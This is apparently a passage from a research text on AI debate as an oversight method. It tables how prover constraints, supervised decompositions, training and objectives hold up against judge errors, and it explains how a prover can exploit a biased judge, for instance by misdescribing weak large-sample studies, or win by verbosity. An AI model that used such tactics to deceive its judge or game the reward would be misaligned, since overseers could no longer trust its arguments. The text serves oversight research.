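| Constraints on the prover | Help against scattered errors, but not against a bias the prover can aim at | Help if the opponent only calculates and picks at random (proved) | A limit on ρ does nothing; fixed forms of argument help |
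| Supervised decompositions | Help if the labels are more reliable than the verdicts | Help only if the labels give the opponent facts it lacks | Help if the examples leave less to choose |
| Better training | Makes a bias worse | Helps an opponent use what it knows, but adds no facts | Does nothing |
| A new objective | Cooperation does not remove the k·d cost (proved) | Weaker competition can help debaters pool knowledge (proved in Young's model) | Randomising may help; a shared reward makes it worse |

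A limit on ρ helps when the judge's errors are scattered, because the prover then needs many false subclaims to support a lie. If at most 49 of 99 studies support a claim and the prover has to show 66, it must misdescribe at least 17, and a judge that misreads one or two of those will still catch the rest. But if the judge is too easily impressed by large samples, the prover can look for 17 weak studies with large samples and misdescribe those.

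Better training makes a biased judge more dangerous because exploiting the bias earns reward, and a stronger optimiser learns to do so sooner. For example, the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained without a word limit learned to win by writing at length. Better training doesn't affect which true argument a prover chooses, because every winning argument earns the same reward. Training on verdicts also doesn't penalise a hidden aim that a prover already has.

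Fixed forms and worked examples can narrow the prover's choice of what to present. A prover that has to report every inspection of the bridge in date order has less freedom to build a case about maintenance than one that selects its own evidence. An opponent could also point out what the prover left out, but only if it is rewarded for doing so, which it isn't if it shares the prover's reward for a win.
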